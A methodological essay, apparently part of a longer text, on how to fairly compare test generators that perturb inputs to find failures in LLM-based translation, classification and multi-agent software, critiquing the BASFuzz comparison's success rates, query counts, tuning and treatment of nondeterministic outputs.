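The first rule suits a comparison of generators best. The experimenters should run the unchanged inputs once, fix the list of eligible ones and give every generator that list. They should also publish how many inputs they sampled and skipped, and how many searches succeeded, failed or ended in an error, so that readers can calculate any of the three rates.

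### Averages over successes

Two generators might be tested on the same ten inputs, five easy and five hard. Generator A succeeds only on the easy ones, using 20 queries each, and stops after 300 queries on each hard one. Generator B succeeds on all ten, using 20 queries on each easy input and 200 on each hard one.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs solved | 5 | 10 |
| Average queries over its own successes | 20 | 110 |
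| Average queries over inputs that both solved | 20 | 20 |
| All queries divided by successes | 320 | 110 |

B is better than A in every way that matters to a tester, but it appears to use more than five times the resources if each generator's average covers only its own successes. The hard inputs raise B's average because B succeeds on them, while A's average excludes them because A fails.

The change rate has the same bias. On Russian texts with Mistral-7B, GreedyFuzz has the lowest change rate of all seven generators, 3.1% against 4.2% for BASFuzz, but it succeeded on only 7% of the texts, against 71% for BASFuzz. A simple explanation is that the few texts GreedyFuzz could break were the ones that needed the fewest changes. Xiao and colleagues offer a more complicated explanation for such results, that hallucination in small models distorts the BLEU scores.

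The experiments in which Xiao and colleagues remove parts of BASFuzz raise a similar question. Adding simulated annealing to plain beam search raised the success rate with Phi-4 on all three translation datasets, but also the average number of queries. On Russian texts, the success rate rose from 62.0% to 65.5% and the average number of queries from 191 to 221. The annealing may waste queries, or it may succeed on additional texts that need long searches. If those additional texts accounted for the whole increase in queries, each would have taken about 780 queries on average. That is possible for long inputs, but we can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

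It is also unclear whether the reported query numbers include failed searches, but a rough calculation suggests that they don't. BASFuzz queries the model once for the original input and once for each word that it ranks. If every word has ten substitutes, the first round takes ten queries and each later round at least twenty, because the beam then holds at least two candidates. A failed search through $n$ words therefore costs at least

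$$1 + n + 10 + 20(n-1) = 21n - 9$$

queries, or 411 for 20 words. On Czech texts with Phi-4, BASFuzz's reported average is 149 queries per success. Its success rate there is 64.6%, so there are about 0.55 failed searches for every successful one. If the 149 queries included the failures, a failed search could cost 272 queries at most, even if the successes cost nothing. An input with 14 words to replace already exceeds that, and the translation prompt alone contributes about six. Words with fewer substitutes would make failed searches cheaper, so the calculation isn't conclusive.

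If ABS's figure of 149 queries per success leaves out failed searches, including them would raise it to at least 374 for inputs with 20 replaceable words, because ABS has about 1.4 failed searches for each success in the same setting. BASFuzz might well compare better with ABS after this correction.

An example in TextAttack shows how easily the two calculations get mixed up. It gives an average of 32.7 queries "among the 157 successful attacks", but 157 is the number of attempts, and only 128 succeeded. If 32.7 is the average over all attempts, the attack used 40.1 queries per success. If it is the average over the 128 successes, the number of queries used in the 29 failures is unknown.

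The number of queries per failure also depends on when a generator stops. BASFuzz stops when it reaches the end of its word list, while ABFS, as Xiao (2025) describes it, has a maximum number of queries. ABFS ranks the words again, by deleting them one at a time, whenever it takes a new candidate from its queue, while BASFuzz ranks them only once. A query count that left out the ranking would therefore favour ABFS.

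A fair report gives two query counts. The first is the average number of queries on inputs that both generators solved, which shows which generator is faster on those inputs. The second is the total number of queries across all searches divided by the number of successes. The report states the query budget with this second figure because a generator that stops sooner uses fewer queries on its failures.

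Comparisons on shared successes work best between two generators at a time, because the set of inputs that all seven solved can't be larger than the set the weakest solved. On German texts with Yi-1.5-34B, GreedyFuzz solved about 23 of 1,000, and an average over those texts would be little evidence of how BASFuzz and MORPHEUS differ on the rest.

### Change rate and prompt length

If a generator replaces two words in a 20-word review, it has changed 10% of the review. If the experimenters also count an 80-word prompt, the same two words are 2% of the input. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "2%" will think the review changed much less than it did.

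The change rates in the BASFuzz comparison must have been calculated over the prompt as well as the review. TextAttack reports an average length of 18.97 words for film reviews from the site that also supplied MR, so replacing one word changes 5.3% of an average review. BASFuzz's average change rates on MR are only 1.0% to 1.3%, which requires a denominator with many more words than the review. If a prompt of about 85 words, like the one in the ABS experiments, is added to the review, one replaced word is 1.0% of the input. BASFuzz therefore seems to have replaced a single word in most of its successful cases.

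Prompt length also distorts comparisons between tasks. BASFuzz may have changed about the same number of words in classification and translation, even though its average change rates of 1.1% and 3.7% make the classification test cases look over three times as subtle. The translation prompt that Xiao and colleagues give as an example has only eight words, so replacing one word in a 20-word sentence after it changes 3.6% of the input.

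Counting the prompt's words in the change rate hides where the changes are, although it doesn't obviously favour any generator within one task, since they all start from the same prompt. Suppose the prompt has 80 words and the review has 20. A generator that replaces one word in the prompt and another that replaces one word in the review both have a change rate of 1%, but the second has changed 5% of the review. If the developer has fixed the prompt, only the second test case can occur in the finished product. A comparison is more informative if it reports the number of changed words separately for the prompt and the text, each with its own length.

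### The best setting and the average

Xiao and colleagues write in the BASFuzz abstract that BASFuzz achieves "a testing effectiveness of 90.335%". This is its success rate on German texts with Llama-3-70B, the highest of its 15 translation results. The average of the 15 is 77.701%, and the lowest is 64.601%.

Much of BASFuzz's 90% success rate comes from the texts and model used in the test. On the same texts with the same model, MORPHEUS succeeded on 86.8% and ABS on 84.5%, so BASFuzz leads MORPHEUS there by only 3.5 points. MORPHEUS's best result is 87.1%, on Czech texts with InternLM2.5-20B. Comparing that figure with BASFuzz's average would make MORPHEUS appear more than 9 points ahead.

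Averages can also hide how uneven a lead is. BASFuzz leads MORPHEUS by 5.3 percentage points on average, but the median lead is 3.2 points. The lead is 17.1 points in one setting (German with InternLM2.5-20B) and nearly zero in another. Without the largest lead, the average would be 4.5 points. To see this variation, readers need the full table, or at least the median and the range.

A selected example can mislead in the same way. In their introduction, Xiao and colleagues contrast VFA's 58.0% "on Llama3_70B" with BASFuzz's 89.1%. Those figures are for Russian texts, where the two generators differ by 31 points. They differ by 17 points on Czech texts and 18 on German ones.

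The abstract also reports a saving of 2,164 seconds per successful test case over the best baseline, meaning MORPHEUS, and the conclusion gives the saving as 83%. If both figures refer to the same averages, MORPHEUS took about 2,608 seconds and BASFuzz about 444. BASFuzz was only 160 seconds faster than ABS, a saving of about 27%. MORPHEUS is the natural comparison for success rate because it came second, but it was slow, so a tester who cares about speed would want to see the comparison with ABS first.

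Experimenters should decide how to calculate the headline number before they have any results. An unweighted average over all settings is a reasonable default if they have no reason to care about some settings more than others. A developer who mostly translates Russian would weight the Russian results more heavily.

### Transfer rates

A transfer experiment takes test cases generated for one model and runs them on another. BASFuzz's Czech test cases for Phi-4 did better on Llama-3-70B than those from a direct search on that model, which suggests that Xiao and colleagues transferred only cases that had already succeeded.

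They don't state this, but the other generators' results also suggest it. On Russian texts, ABFS's transferred cases succeeded 81.7% of the time on Llama-3-70B, while ABFS itself succeeded on 59.5% of texts when it searched on that model. If both rates were out of 1,000 texts, one attempt with a ready-made input would have succeeded on 817 and a whole search adapted to the model on only 595, which is hard to believe. If the transfer rate is instead out of the roughly 610 texts on which ABFS succeeded with Phi-4, the transferred cases succeeded on about 498, which is plausible.

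On that assumption, multiplying the success rate on Phi-4 by the transfer rate gives the share of all texts for which the transferred cases worked. These are the results for Czech texts, with a direct search on Llama-3-70B in the last column:

| Generator | Success on Phi-4 | Reported transfer rate | Transferred successes, share of all texts | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPHEUS | 54.9% | 82.0% | 45.0% | 76.3% |
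| ABS | 41.9% | 87.2% | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| ABFS | 38.4% | 88.3% | 33.9% | 74.0% |
| BASFuzz | 64.6% | 90.0% | 58.1% | 79.5% |

When all texts are the denominator, direct search beats transfer for every generator. ABFS has the second-highest reported transfer rate but the lowest rate over all texts, because it had so few successes to transfer. BASFuzz's lead over ABFS grows from 2 points in the reported transfer rates to 24 over all texts.

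The correction also reverses the earlier comparison with MORPHEUS's direct search on Llama-3-70B. BASFuzz's transferred successes are about 60% of all texts in the three datasets, below MORPHEUS's 83.1%.

The reported transfer rate is still useful for a different purpose, estimating how likely a test case that works on one model is to work on another. To compare it with a direct search, the experimenters should run that search on the same texts for which the generator found a working test case on the first model. They should also run the unchanged texts on the second model and leave out those that fail. Otherwise, the transfer rate will include mistakes that the second model makes even on the unchanged texts.

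### Distinct failures

A success rate counts each seed input at most once and treats all successes alike. Hundreds of successes may have the same cause, especially if a generator can change the prompt, which is the same for every seed. Suppose generator A succeeds on 600 of 1,000 texts. In 540 cases it replaced "translate" with "interpret" in the prompt, and three other causes account for 20 cases each. Generator B succeeds on 300 of the same texts, with 12 causes that account for 25 cases each. A's success rate is twice as high, but it finds only four defects for the developer to repair, while B finds 12.

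The number of causes is a simple measure of diversity, although it gives a cause with one case as much weight as a cause with hundreds. Ecologists who count species have the same problem and often use an effective number instead:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of successes with cause $i$. $D$ is 12 for generator B and 1.2 for generator A, because nearly all of A's successes have the same cause.

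The difficult part is deciding which failures have the same cause. Testers of ordinary programs often group crashes by where in the code the program stopped, but a mistranslation has no crash location. A rough method is to group test cases by the word the generator replaced and the kind of error in the output. A better method is to repair one defect and rerun all the saved cases. If rewording the prompt makes 540 of them pass, those 540 probably had the same cause.

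A comparison is also more useful if it reports how many seed texts only one generator succeeded on. Two generators with 50% success rates may succeed on the same texts or on opposite halves of the sample. MORPHEUS changes inflections and BASFuzz replaces words, so a developer might gain more from running both than from running only the higher-ranked one, even if its lead is clear.

### Coverage

Distinct failures show what a generator found, but not which parts of the software it left untested. Testers of ordinary programs look for untested parts by measuring coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests execute. An LLM runs much the same code whatever text it receives, so code coverage reveals little about it. A useful coverage measure for LLM software has to count something other than statements or branches.

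*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a list for multi-agent systems, where several LLM-based agents share a task. One example is an application that makes short videos using a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. The director should end the process once the video is finished. But the application's settings don't let any agent speak twice in a row, so the director can't send the closing message right after the finished video, and the system gets stuck in a loop. A few tests of the main function could easily miss this.

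FLARE, their tool, uses an LLM to read the application's source code, prompts and tool descriptions and list the possible behaviours. The list is the denominator for two kinds of coverage:

| | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| Intra-agent coverage | the separate tasks that each agent can perform, and three kinds of abnormal behaviour: producing no valid output three turns in a row, continuing after the work should have ended, and drifting away from the assigned task |
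| Inter-agent coverage | the valid sequences in which the agents can interact under the application's communication rules |

FLARE then fuzzes the application, prioritising inputs that reach behaviours not yet covered. Besides the user's request, it changes the descriptions of the agents' abilities and the order in which the agents start, so users of the finished application may be unable to trigger some of the behaviour it reaches.

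Hui and colleagues report that FLARE reached 96.9% inter-agent coverage on 16 open-source applications, compared with 87.4% for the baselines, and 91.1% intra-agent coverage, compared with 90.1%. FLARE also executed 94.2% of statements, 7.2 percentage points more than the baselines, and 81.7% of branches, 4.9 points more.

The number of failures differs far more than the coverage. In the introduction, Hui and colleagues report that FLARE found 61 distinct failures specific to multi-agent systems and 5 crashes, while the baselines found between 2 and 6 crashes. (The abstract gives 56 previously unknown failures, which would fit if the 61 included the crashes, but the introduction lists them separately.) FLARE's coverage lead of 1 to 10 points can hardly explain this gap. FLARE has two LLM-based agents that compare the execution logs with the expected behaviour, so it can recognize failures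 that don't crash the program. The baselines may have triggered some of the same failures without detecting them, so high coverage is of little use unless the tool also checks whether the covered behaviour is correct.

The denominator of FLARE's coverage is also less certain than a count of lines in a program, because an LLM lists the behaviours and may miss some. If it lists 50 behaviours and the tests reach 45, coverage is 90%. If it missed another 10 that the tests never reach, the true figure is 75%. Experimenters can still compare generators by measuring them all against one fixed list, ideally after someone who knows the application has checked it.

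If the abnormal behaviours in the list count towards the total, an application whose agents never fall silent, get stuck in a loop or drift off task can't reach full intra-agent coverage, however thorough the tests are. Counting normal behaviour as coverage and abnormal behaviour as failures would avoid this.

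## Give every generator the same means

A generator that may change more words, try more candidates or use a larger dictionary will usually succeed more often, even if its search is no better. Experimenters have to decide which of these belong to the generator and which are conditions of the test. The seed inputs, the editable text, the limits on changes, the query budget and the machine are conditions and should be the same for every generator. The search method and the source of replacement words are usually parts of the generator. A developer choosing a tool can leave both as published, but someone who claims to have a better search has to run the old and new searches with the same source of replacement words.

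The BASFuzz comparison kept some of these means equal but not others:

| Means | BASFuzz comparison |
|---|---|
| Seed inputs | 1,000 random texts per experiment, from the same datasets |
| Editable text | prompt and text for BASFuzz, ABS and ABFS; not stated for the others |
| Replacement words | a different source for most generators |
| Limit on changes | built into ABFS; none in BASFuzz |
| Query budget | built into ABFS; BASFuzz continues until it runs out of words |
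| Time | no stated limit per text, but no generators that average over 180 minutes per success |
| Hardware | the same type of machine, with A100 graphics processors |
| Tuning | pilot experiments for BASFuzz, published settings for the others |

### How much a generator may change

On translation, MORPHEUS changed 17.355% of the words on average, about seven in a 40-word input, and succeeded on 72.363% of the texts. BASFuzz changed 3.748% of the words and succeeded on 77.701% of the texts. BASFuzz had the higher success rate and the lower change rate in all 15 settings. On Russian texts with Mistral-7B, where the success rates were nearly equal, MORPHEUS changed almost four times as many words. On German texts with Phi-4, MORPHEUS changed 36% of the input.

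A common limit would therefore probably increase BASFuzz's lead, but the averages can't prove it because they count all the words MORPHEUS changed, which may be more than it needed to change. A greedy search can collect changes that each lower BLEU a little, and some of them may be unnecessary once a later change has pushed the score below the threshold. Testers of ordinary programs often shrink a failing input by removing parts of it while checking that it still fails. Experimenters can do the same here by undoing one change at a time and leaving it undone if the translation still fails. For seven changes, one pass takes seven queries. They should do this for every generator and count the queries.

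To compare generators at a common cap, experimenters enforce the cap during the search. Running the generators without a cap and then discarding successes with too many changes takes less work, but it usually underestimates what a generator could do. A generator that stopped after succeeding with seven changed words might have succeeded with two if the cap had required it.

For short inputs, a cap on the number of changed words is better than a cap on the percentage, because a 5% cap allows one change in a 28-word input and none in a 19-word input. Neither cap limits the change in meaning, so the comparison still needs its validity check.

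A generator with its own cap, such as ABFS, is at a disadvantage against one without a cap. Xiao and colleagues' policy was to follow published settings, which suggests they kept ABFS's cap. If so, ABFS had to stop on some texts where BASFuzz could have continued. Experimenters can either remove such a cap or impose it on every generator.

### Draw the whole curve

A single success rate describes one query budget and one cap. We can describe a generator $g$ more fully with

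$$S_g(q, c) = \frac{\text{number of seeds with } Q_i(c) \le q}{N}$$

where $Q_i(c)$ is the number of queries the generator needs for its first success on seed $i$ if it may change at most $c$ words. If it never succeeds, $Q_i(c)$ is infinite. Holding $c$ fixed and plotting $S_g$ against $q$ gives a curve of success against queries. Holding $q$ fixed and plotting $S_g$ against $c$ gives a curve of success against changes.

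The curves of two generators can cross. Here is a made-up example with a fixed cap on changes:

| Queries per text | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 12% |
| 100 | 42% | 30% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 54% | 66% |

A will score 12 points higher than B if the experimenter allows 100 queries, and 12 points lower if the experimenter allows 400. Both results are correct for their budgets, so an experimenter who chooses the budget after seeing the curves can decide which generator wins.

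The right query budget per text depends on whether queries or texts are scarce. Suppose a tester can run 40,000 queries and has plenty of texts. A finds failures on 240 of 800 texts using 50 queries per text, while B finds failures on only 66 of 100 texts using 400 queries per text. (This assumes that every search uses its full allowance, though in practice successful searches stop earlier.) If the tester has only 100 texts, B is the better choice, because A would find failures on at most 54 of them.

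Which generator succeeds more often can also depend on the number of changes they make to each text. A generator that changes inflections might succeed on 15% of texts with one change and 80% with eight, while one that uses synonyms might succeed on 40% with one change and 65% with eight.

One long run is usually enough to plot success against queries, because the experimenters can record the query count at each success and read off the results for smaller budgets. This doesn't work if the generator plans its search around the budget, for example by lowering a temperature so that it reaches its minimum in the last round. BASFuzz's temperature depends only on the number of rounds so far, so one run is enough. Plotting success against the number of changes requires a separate run for each cap on changes.

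BASFuzz has no fixed query budget. With six candidates in the beam and ten substitutes per word, it tries up to 60 versions in a round, and a text with 40 replaceable words could take more than 2,000 queries. A generator with a limit of a few hundred would stop well before that. The extra queries also give BASFuzz more chances to succeed by accident.

All queries to the model under test should count toward the budget, including those for the original text and for ranking the words. When the budget is small, ranking leaves fewer queries for the search, and a long list of substitutes means the search can try fewer words. Xiao and colleagues let ABFS keep 25 substitutes per word, compared with ten in BASFuzz. If a generator has 150 queries and uses 21 to test the original text and rank 20 words, the remaining 129 are enough to try 12 words with ten substitutes each, but only five words with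 25.

### Queries and seconds

Two generators can rank differently by queries than by time. Xiao and colleagues tested a variant of BASFuzz that takes its substitutes from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, instead of the multilingual word network and the embedding model. On Czech texts with Phi-4, the full version needed fewer queries per success than the variant (149 versus 210) but more time (284 seconds versus 224). The embedding model that BASFuzz uses to choose substitutes is an LLM, and the query count doesn't include its running time.

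The full version is cheaper for a tester who pays a commercial provider for each call. The GloVe variant is faster for someone with their own machine, although it succeeded on slightly fewer texts (61.2% compared with 64.6%).

Time is also harder to interpret. In the same experiments, BASFuzz with plain beam search used only 4% more queries per success than the full version but took 60% more time. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two averages may cover different searches, the replies may have been longer, or the machine may have been busier.

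Some generators also gain more from good hardware than others. A beam search can send all the candidates of a round to the model at once, while a generator that waits for each reply before choosing its next query leaves much of a large machine idle. It is best to fix the budget in queries, because another team can reproduce that, and to report time with the machine used and the number of queries it handled in parallel.

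### Separate the search from the words

When a new generator has both a new search algorithm and a new source of words, you can't tell from its success rate which of them helped. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) criticized this practice in *Searching for a Search Method*, a study of generators for smaller neural networks. Papers proposing a new search algorithm had often also changed the search space, which is the set of changed texts a generator is allowed to reach.

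"Searching for a Search Method" compares search algorithms on the same search space, and repeats the comparison for several search spaces and query budgets. It recommends greedy search with word importance ranking when time is short or the texts are long, and beam search or particle swarm optimization otherwise.

Ranking words before replacing them saves queries on long texts. As a rough example, if a text has 100 replaceable words with ten substitutes each, a search that considers every word needs 1,000 queries before it makes its first change. Ranking the words takes 100 queries, and the search then needs only ten for each word it tries. ABS and BASFuzz combine such a ranking with beam search.

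Xiao and colleagues measured the effects of BASFuzz's parts separately, but only with Phi-4. The table shows success rates for BASFuzz, for two versions that each have one part replaced, and for ABS.

| | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 64.601% | 72.651% | 69.899% |
| BASFuzz with plain beam search | 54.732% | 64.125% | 62.047% |
| BASFuzz with WordNet synonyms | 51.961% | 64.158% | 59.860% |
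| ABS | 41.949% | 46.491% | 60.599% |

On Czech texts, BASFuzz loses 9.9 points with the simpler search and 12.6 points with the simpler source of words, so the source of words matters at least as much as the search.

BASFuzz leads ABS by 22.7 points on Czech texts, but it also has a better source of words than ABS, which uses WordNet. The last two rows compare the two searches most closely, because both generators use WordNet synonyms. There, BASFuzz leads by 10.0 points on Czech texts and 17.7 on German ones. On Russian texts, its 9.3-point lead disappears, and ABS is 0.7 points ahead.

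Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two generators may keep different numbers of synonyms per word. It also doesn't test ABS's search with BASFuzz's words. If ABS reached 70% on Russian texts with those words, BASFuzz's search would have no advantage there.

The larger source of words combines a multilingual network, which supplies related words, with an embedding model that filters them. Replacing WordNet synonyms with the network's related words raised the Czech success rate from 52.0% to 58.8%, and filtering those words raised it to 64.6%. The related words include broader and narrower terms, so some of the first gain may come from invalid test cases.

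It is also unclear which part of the new search helps. On Czech texts, adding simulated annealing to plain beam search raised the success rate by 2.9 points, and adding the entropy rule for the beam width raised it by 2.0. The complete search is 9.9 points better than plain beam search, about twice their combined gains. The two parts may work especially well together, or the extra gain may come from elitism, which Xiao and colleagues didn't test separately.

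### Can every generator edit the text?

ABS may have had a more basic disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues describe traditional WordNet resources as limited to English, but the texts to be translated were in Czech, German and Russian. They say they adapted the baselines' objective functions and their interaction with the model, but don't mention giving ABS another dictionary. Without one, ABS could replace little except the words of the English prompt.

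ABS's change rate doesn't rule this out. ABS changed 8.5% of the words on average, or two or three in a 28-word input, and the example prompt has about six words that aren't stop words.

The classification results fit this explanation, because those texts are in English and BASFuzz leads ABS by 5.0 points on them, compared with 14.8 on translation. But on translation ABS has to search with BLEU, which it was not designed to do, and that could also explain the larger gap.

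Experimenters can check for this problem before the main run without querying the model. For each generator, they count how many words in the seed texts have at least one permitted substitute. If the count is close to zero, they should give the generator a suitable dictionary or state that it can change only the prompt.

### Who gets tuned

Xiao and colleagues chose BASFuzz's settings through pilot experiments and kept the baselines' published settings. They were open about this and did it for fairness and reproducibility. They also used the same BASFuzz settings in every experiment instead of adjusting them for each model.

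If experimenters keep the published settings, readers know which generator the name refers to, and nobody can suspect the experimenters of choosing bad values for a competitor. Many users never change the defaults, so the result also shows what those users would get.

But most of the baselines' settings were chosen for smaller networks, and those of ABS and ABFS for classifying texts with older LLMs, while BASFuzz's were chosen for the comparison it won. Some of BASFuzz's lead may therefore come from its tuning.

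When Xiao and colleagues introduced ABS, they adjusted its maximum beam width between 6 and 10 because they found that longer texts and more robust models needed a wider beam. In the later comparison, they describe Phi-4 as more robust than Llama-3-70B, and ABS did worst on Phi-4 for Czech and German. A wider beam might have helped, although most other generators also struggled with Phi-4.

Tuning is equal if every generator gets the same number of pilot queries for comparing its published settings with a few alternatives. The tuning doesn't have to find the best possible settings for each one. A generator with more adjustable settings gets no extra trials. ABFS has only three such settings and BASFuzz has at least seven, so unlimited tuning would probably favour BASFuzz.

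The pilot texts must not appear in the main comparison, since settings chosen on the test texts may suit those texts better than others. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they kept the pilot and test texts separate.

I would report two success rates for each generator, one with its published settings and one with tuned settings. If BASFuzz leads only when the other generators use their published settings, a user without time for tuning still has a reason to prefer it, but the result is poor evidence that its search method is better.

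### Who takes part

A tester with a deadline would also exclude slow methods. The exact limit that Xiao and colleagues chose, 180 minutes per success, probably mattered little, because MORPHEUS took about 43 minutes and the excluded methods with reported times took more than 300.

Still, because the slow methods were excluded, the results support a claim that BASFuzz is the best of the faster generators tested, but not that it finds the most failures. The excluded methods include particle swarm optimization, one of the two that Yoo and colleagues recommend when time is not short. A slow method might succeed on more texts than BASFuzz if it had enough queries. At about two seconds per query, as in the BASFuzz experiments with Phi-4, 500 minutes would be enough for 15,000 queries. Running the slow methods with the same budget as the others would show how well they do under a deadline.

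Selecting methods before the comparison can also hide results. Xiao and colleagues implemented 17 existing methods for the ABS experiments but compared ABS with only five, which they chose for higher effectiveness and efficiency. Two of the five, CheckList and StressTest, averaged only about 33% and 27%, so the results for the other 12 would be useful. Most of the methods date from before 2022, because later research has focused on generators that receive only the label. Those could have been included too, since a generator that doesn't use confidence scores can still run in a test that provides them.

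In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues used the same five baselines and left out ABS. ABFS had an average success rate of about 74%, compared with 68.177% for the best baseline, PWWS. The ABS paper reports the same average for PWWS, on the same models and datasets, and 86.1% for ABS. ABFS was designed to make small, natural changes, which may justify a lower success rate, but readers can't judge that tradeoff if ABS is missing from the table. The BASFuzz comparison includes both ABS and ABFS.

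### A baseline written for the comparison

GreedyFuzz, which Xiao and colleagues wrote themselves, succeeded on only 2% to 9% of texts in the translation experiments.

GreedyFuzz's results are poor evidence against greedy search in general, because other greedy generators did far better. MORPHEUS averaged 72% on translation. In classification, TextFooler averaged 68% and PWWS 66%, compared with 33% for GreedyFuzz.

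The experiments with Phi-4 make GreedyFuzz's low score even more puzzling. Plain beam search with BASFuzz's words succeeded on 54.7% of Czech texts, while GreedyFuzz succeeded on 4.0%. A greedy search is a beam search that keeps only one candidate, and this difference alone seems unlikely to eliminate nine tenths of the successes. GreedyFuzz probably also uses worse words or a different stopping rule, but Xiao and colleagues describe it too briefly to tell.

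Including a weak baseline makes the new generator look better when a paper reports its largest improvement over a baseline or the number of competitors it beat. It doesn't change the order of the other generators.

A random search would be a more useful baseline. It uses the new generator's words, constraints and query budget, but picks the words to replace and their substitutes at random. If it succeeds on 60% of texts and the new generator succeeds on 78%, the new generator's search method accounts for 18 percentage points. The other 60 come from the words, the budget and the weakness of the model.

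### Which competitor to measure against

BASFuzz's large time saving over MORPHEUS comes with a small lead in success rate. Against ABS, it is the other way round:

| BASFuzz compared with | MORPHEUS | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in success rate | 5.3 points | 14.8 points |
| Time saved per success | 2,164 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Change rate of the competitor (BASFuzz: 3.7%) | 17.4% | 8.5% |

BASFuzz is better than both on all three measures, so the choice of competitor changes only the size of its advantage. Xiao and colleagues rightly use MORPHEUS as the comparison for both success rate and time in their conclusion. Taking the larger number from each column would have suggested a lead of 14.8 points and a saving of 2,164 seconds, a combination BASFuzz didn't achieve against any single competitor.

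The BASFuzz paper compares BASFuzz's time and query counts only with those of MORPHEUS and ABS, the two baselines with the highest success rates. VFA and ABFS both succeeded on more than 58% of texts. If either is fast, it may find more failures per hour than BASFuzz even with a lower success rate, because it can work through more texts. An efficiency table should therefore include every generator.

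### A comparison that a tester could run

Suppose a developer wants to test software that translates German into English with a fixed prompt. They are considering BASFuzz, ABS and MORPHEUS, and they also want to know whether BASFuzz owes its results to its search or its words. Six runs would answer both questions:

| Run | Search | Source of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BASFuzz | BASFuzz's words |
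| 2 | ABS | BASFuzz's words |
| 3 | BASFuzz | German synonyms for ABS |
| 4 | ABS | German synonyms for ABS |
| 5 | random | BASFuzz's words |
| 6 | MORPHEUS | German inflections |

Runs 1, 4 and 6 compare the complete generators, with ABS and MORPHEUS adapted to German. Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the search, as do runs 3 and 4. Runs 1 and 3 differ only in the words, as do runs 2 and 4. Run 5 measures how well BASFuzz's words work without a clever search.

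Before starting, the developer writes down the following rules:

1. All runs use the same 300 German texts, which the software translates acceptably before any change.
2. A generator may change at most three words of the German text and nothing in the prompt. All runs have the same list of stop words and the same check on meaning.
3. Each search gets 200 queries per text, including those for ranking words and undoing unnecessary changes.
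4. BASFuzz, ABS and MORPHEUS each get five trials for tuning, one of them with the published settings, on 30 other texts. Runs 2 and 3 use the settings chosen for their search.
5. The main result is the share of the 300 texts with a valid failure within 200 queries. The report also gives the shares for 25, 50 and 100 queries.

The main comparison takes at most 6 × 300 × 200 = 360,000 queries and the tuning at most 3 × 5 × 30 × 200 = 90,000. At two seconds each, the 450,000 queries take 250 hours, or about ten and a half days on one machine. If that is too long, the developer can use fewer texts or allow fewer queries, as long as they decide before seeing any results.

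It also helps to finish all six runs on one text before starting the next. If money or time runs out after 180 texts, every generator will have worked on the same 180 with the same budget.

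## Separate real differences from randomness

Two generators with the same texts and budget can still get different success rates by chance. The generator itself can be random. BASFuzz, for example, makes random choices when it accepts a worse candidate, keeps its best one and fills its beam. The sample also matters, because a different 1,000 texts might have been easier to break. Finally, the LLM can answer the same input differently from one query to the next.

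### The same input, different answers

LLMs often give different outputs for identical inputs, even at temperature zero, where they are supposed to pick the most probable next token every time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, although the outputs shared most of their words. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

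The variation at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. A server processes queries from many users together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each query. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), concludes that answers vary mainly because the load on servers, and therefore the batch size, keeps changing.

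Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities measured on several types of graphics processor and at several batch sizes varied negligibly near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. A classifier that gives a label a probability close to 1 will therefore repeat it reliably. But a test generator pushes texts towards the point where two labels are equally probable, so its test cases are more likely than the seeds to get unstable answers.

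Experimenters can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it. Individual results can also vary between runs while the average stays stable. In the paper's three runs of the same task, GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

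Xiao and colleagues don't state the temperature in the BASFuzz comparison, so readers can't judge how much the models' answers varied.

### Successes by accident

A long search can appear to succeed even if its changes have no effect, as in the earlier example of a translation that fails on 2% of samples. If a classifier independently mislabels an unchanged review on 1% of queries, the probability of at least one mislabeling in $q$ queries is $1 - 0.99^{q}$, or 78% for 150 queries. The table also includes a classifier with a 0.1% error rate.

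| Queries per text | Wrong on 1% of queries | Wrong on 0.1% of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 45% |

MORPHEUS made 591 more queries per success than BASFuzz on average, so accidental successes in that comparison probably helped MORPHEUS more.

The calculation assumes that every review has the same error rate. If 2% of the reviews get a wrong label half the time and the rest never do, the average error rate is still 1%, but 150 queries per review produce accidental successes on only 2% of the reviews. Experimenters therefore need to estimate the error rate for each seed text by sending it many times. Counting changed outputs is not enough, because two replies can differ in wording but give the same label.

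Chance successes also distort query counts. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) describes random testing in which each try has a 1% chance of success. A search takes 100 tries on average, but the most likely number is one, and half of all searches need no more than 69. A generator with many accidental successes can therefore look fast if the average includes only its successful searches.

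### Rerun the successes and resend the seeds

The simplest remedy is to send each successful test case to the model again, say five times, and accept it if at least three of the new outputs are failures. The output that ended the search doesn't count, since the generator stopped because that output was a failure.

| How often the test case really fails | Chance of passing the check |
|---|---|
| 1% of queries | 0.001% |
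| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% |

This check removes nearly all pure accidents and keeps nearly all reliable failures. Cases in between are harder to classify. If a contract translation never fails with the original wording but fails on 20% of queries with a rewording, the rewording has exposed a real defect, and a developer may want a lower threshold to catch it. The threshold is part of the success criterion, so experimenters should set it before the comparison.

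If a test case doesn't pass, the generator should be able to continue with the rest of its budget. Reruns count toward that budget.

Reruns on an idle machine with a fixed batch size may return identical answers, even if the answer would vary on a busy server. Reruns should therefore use conditions similar to those the product will run under.

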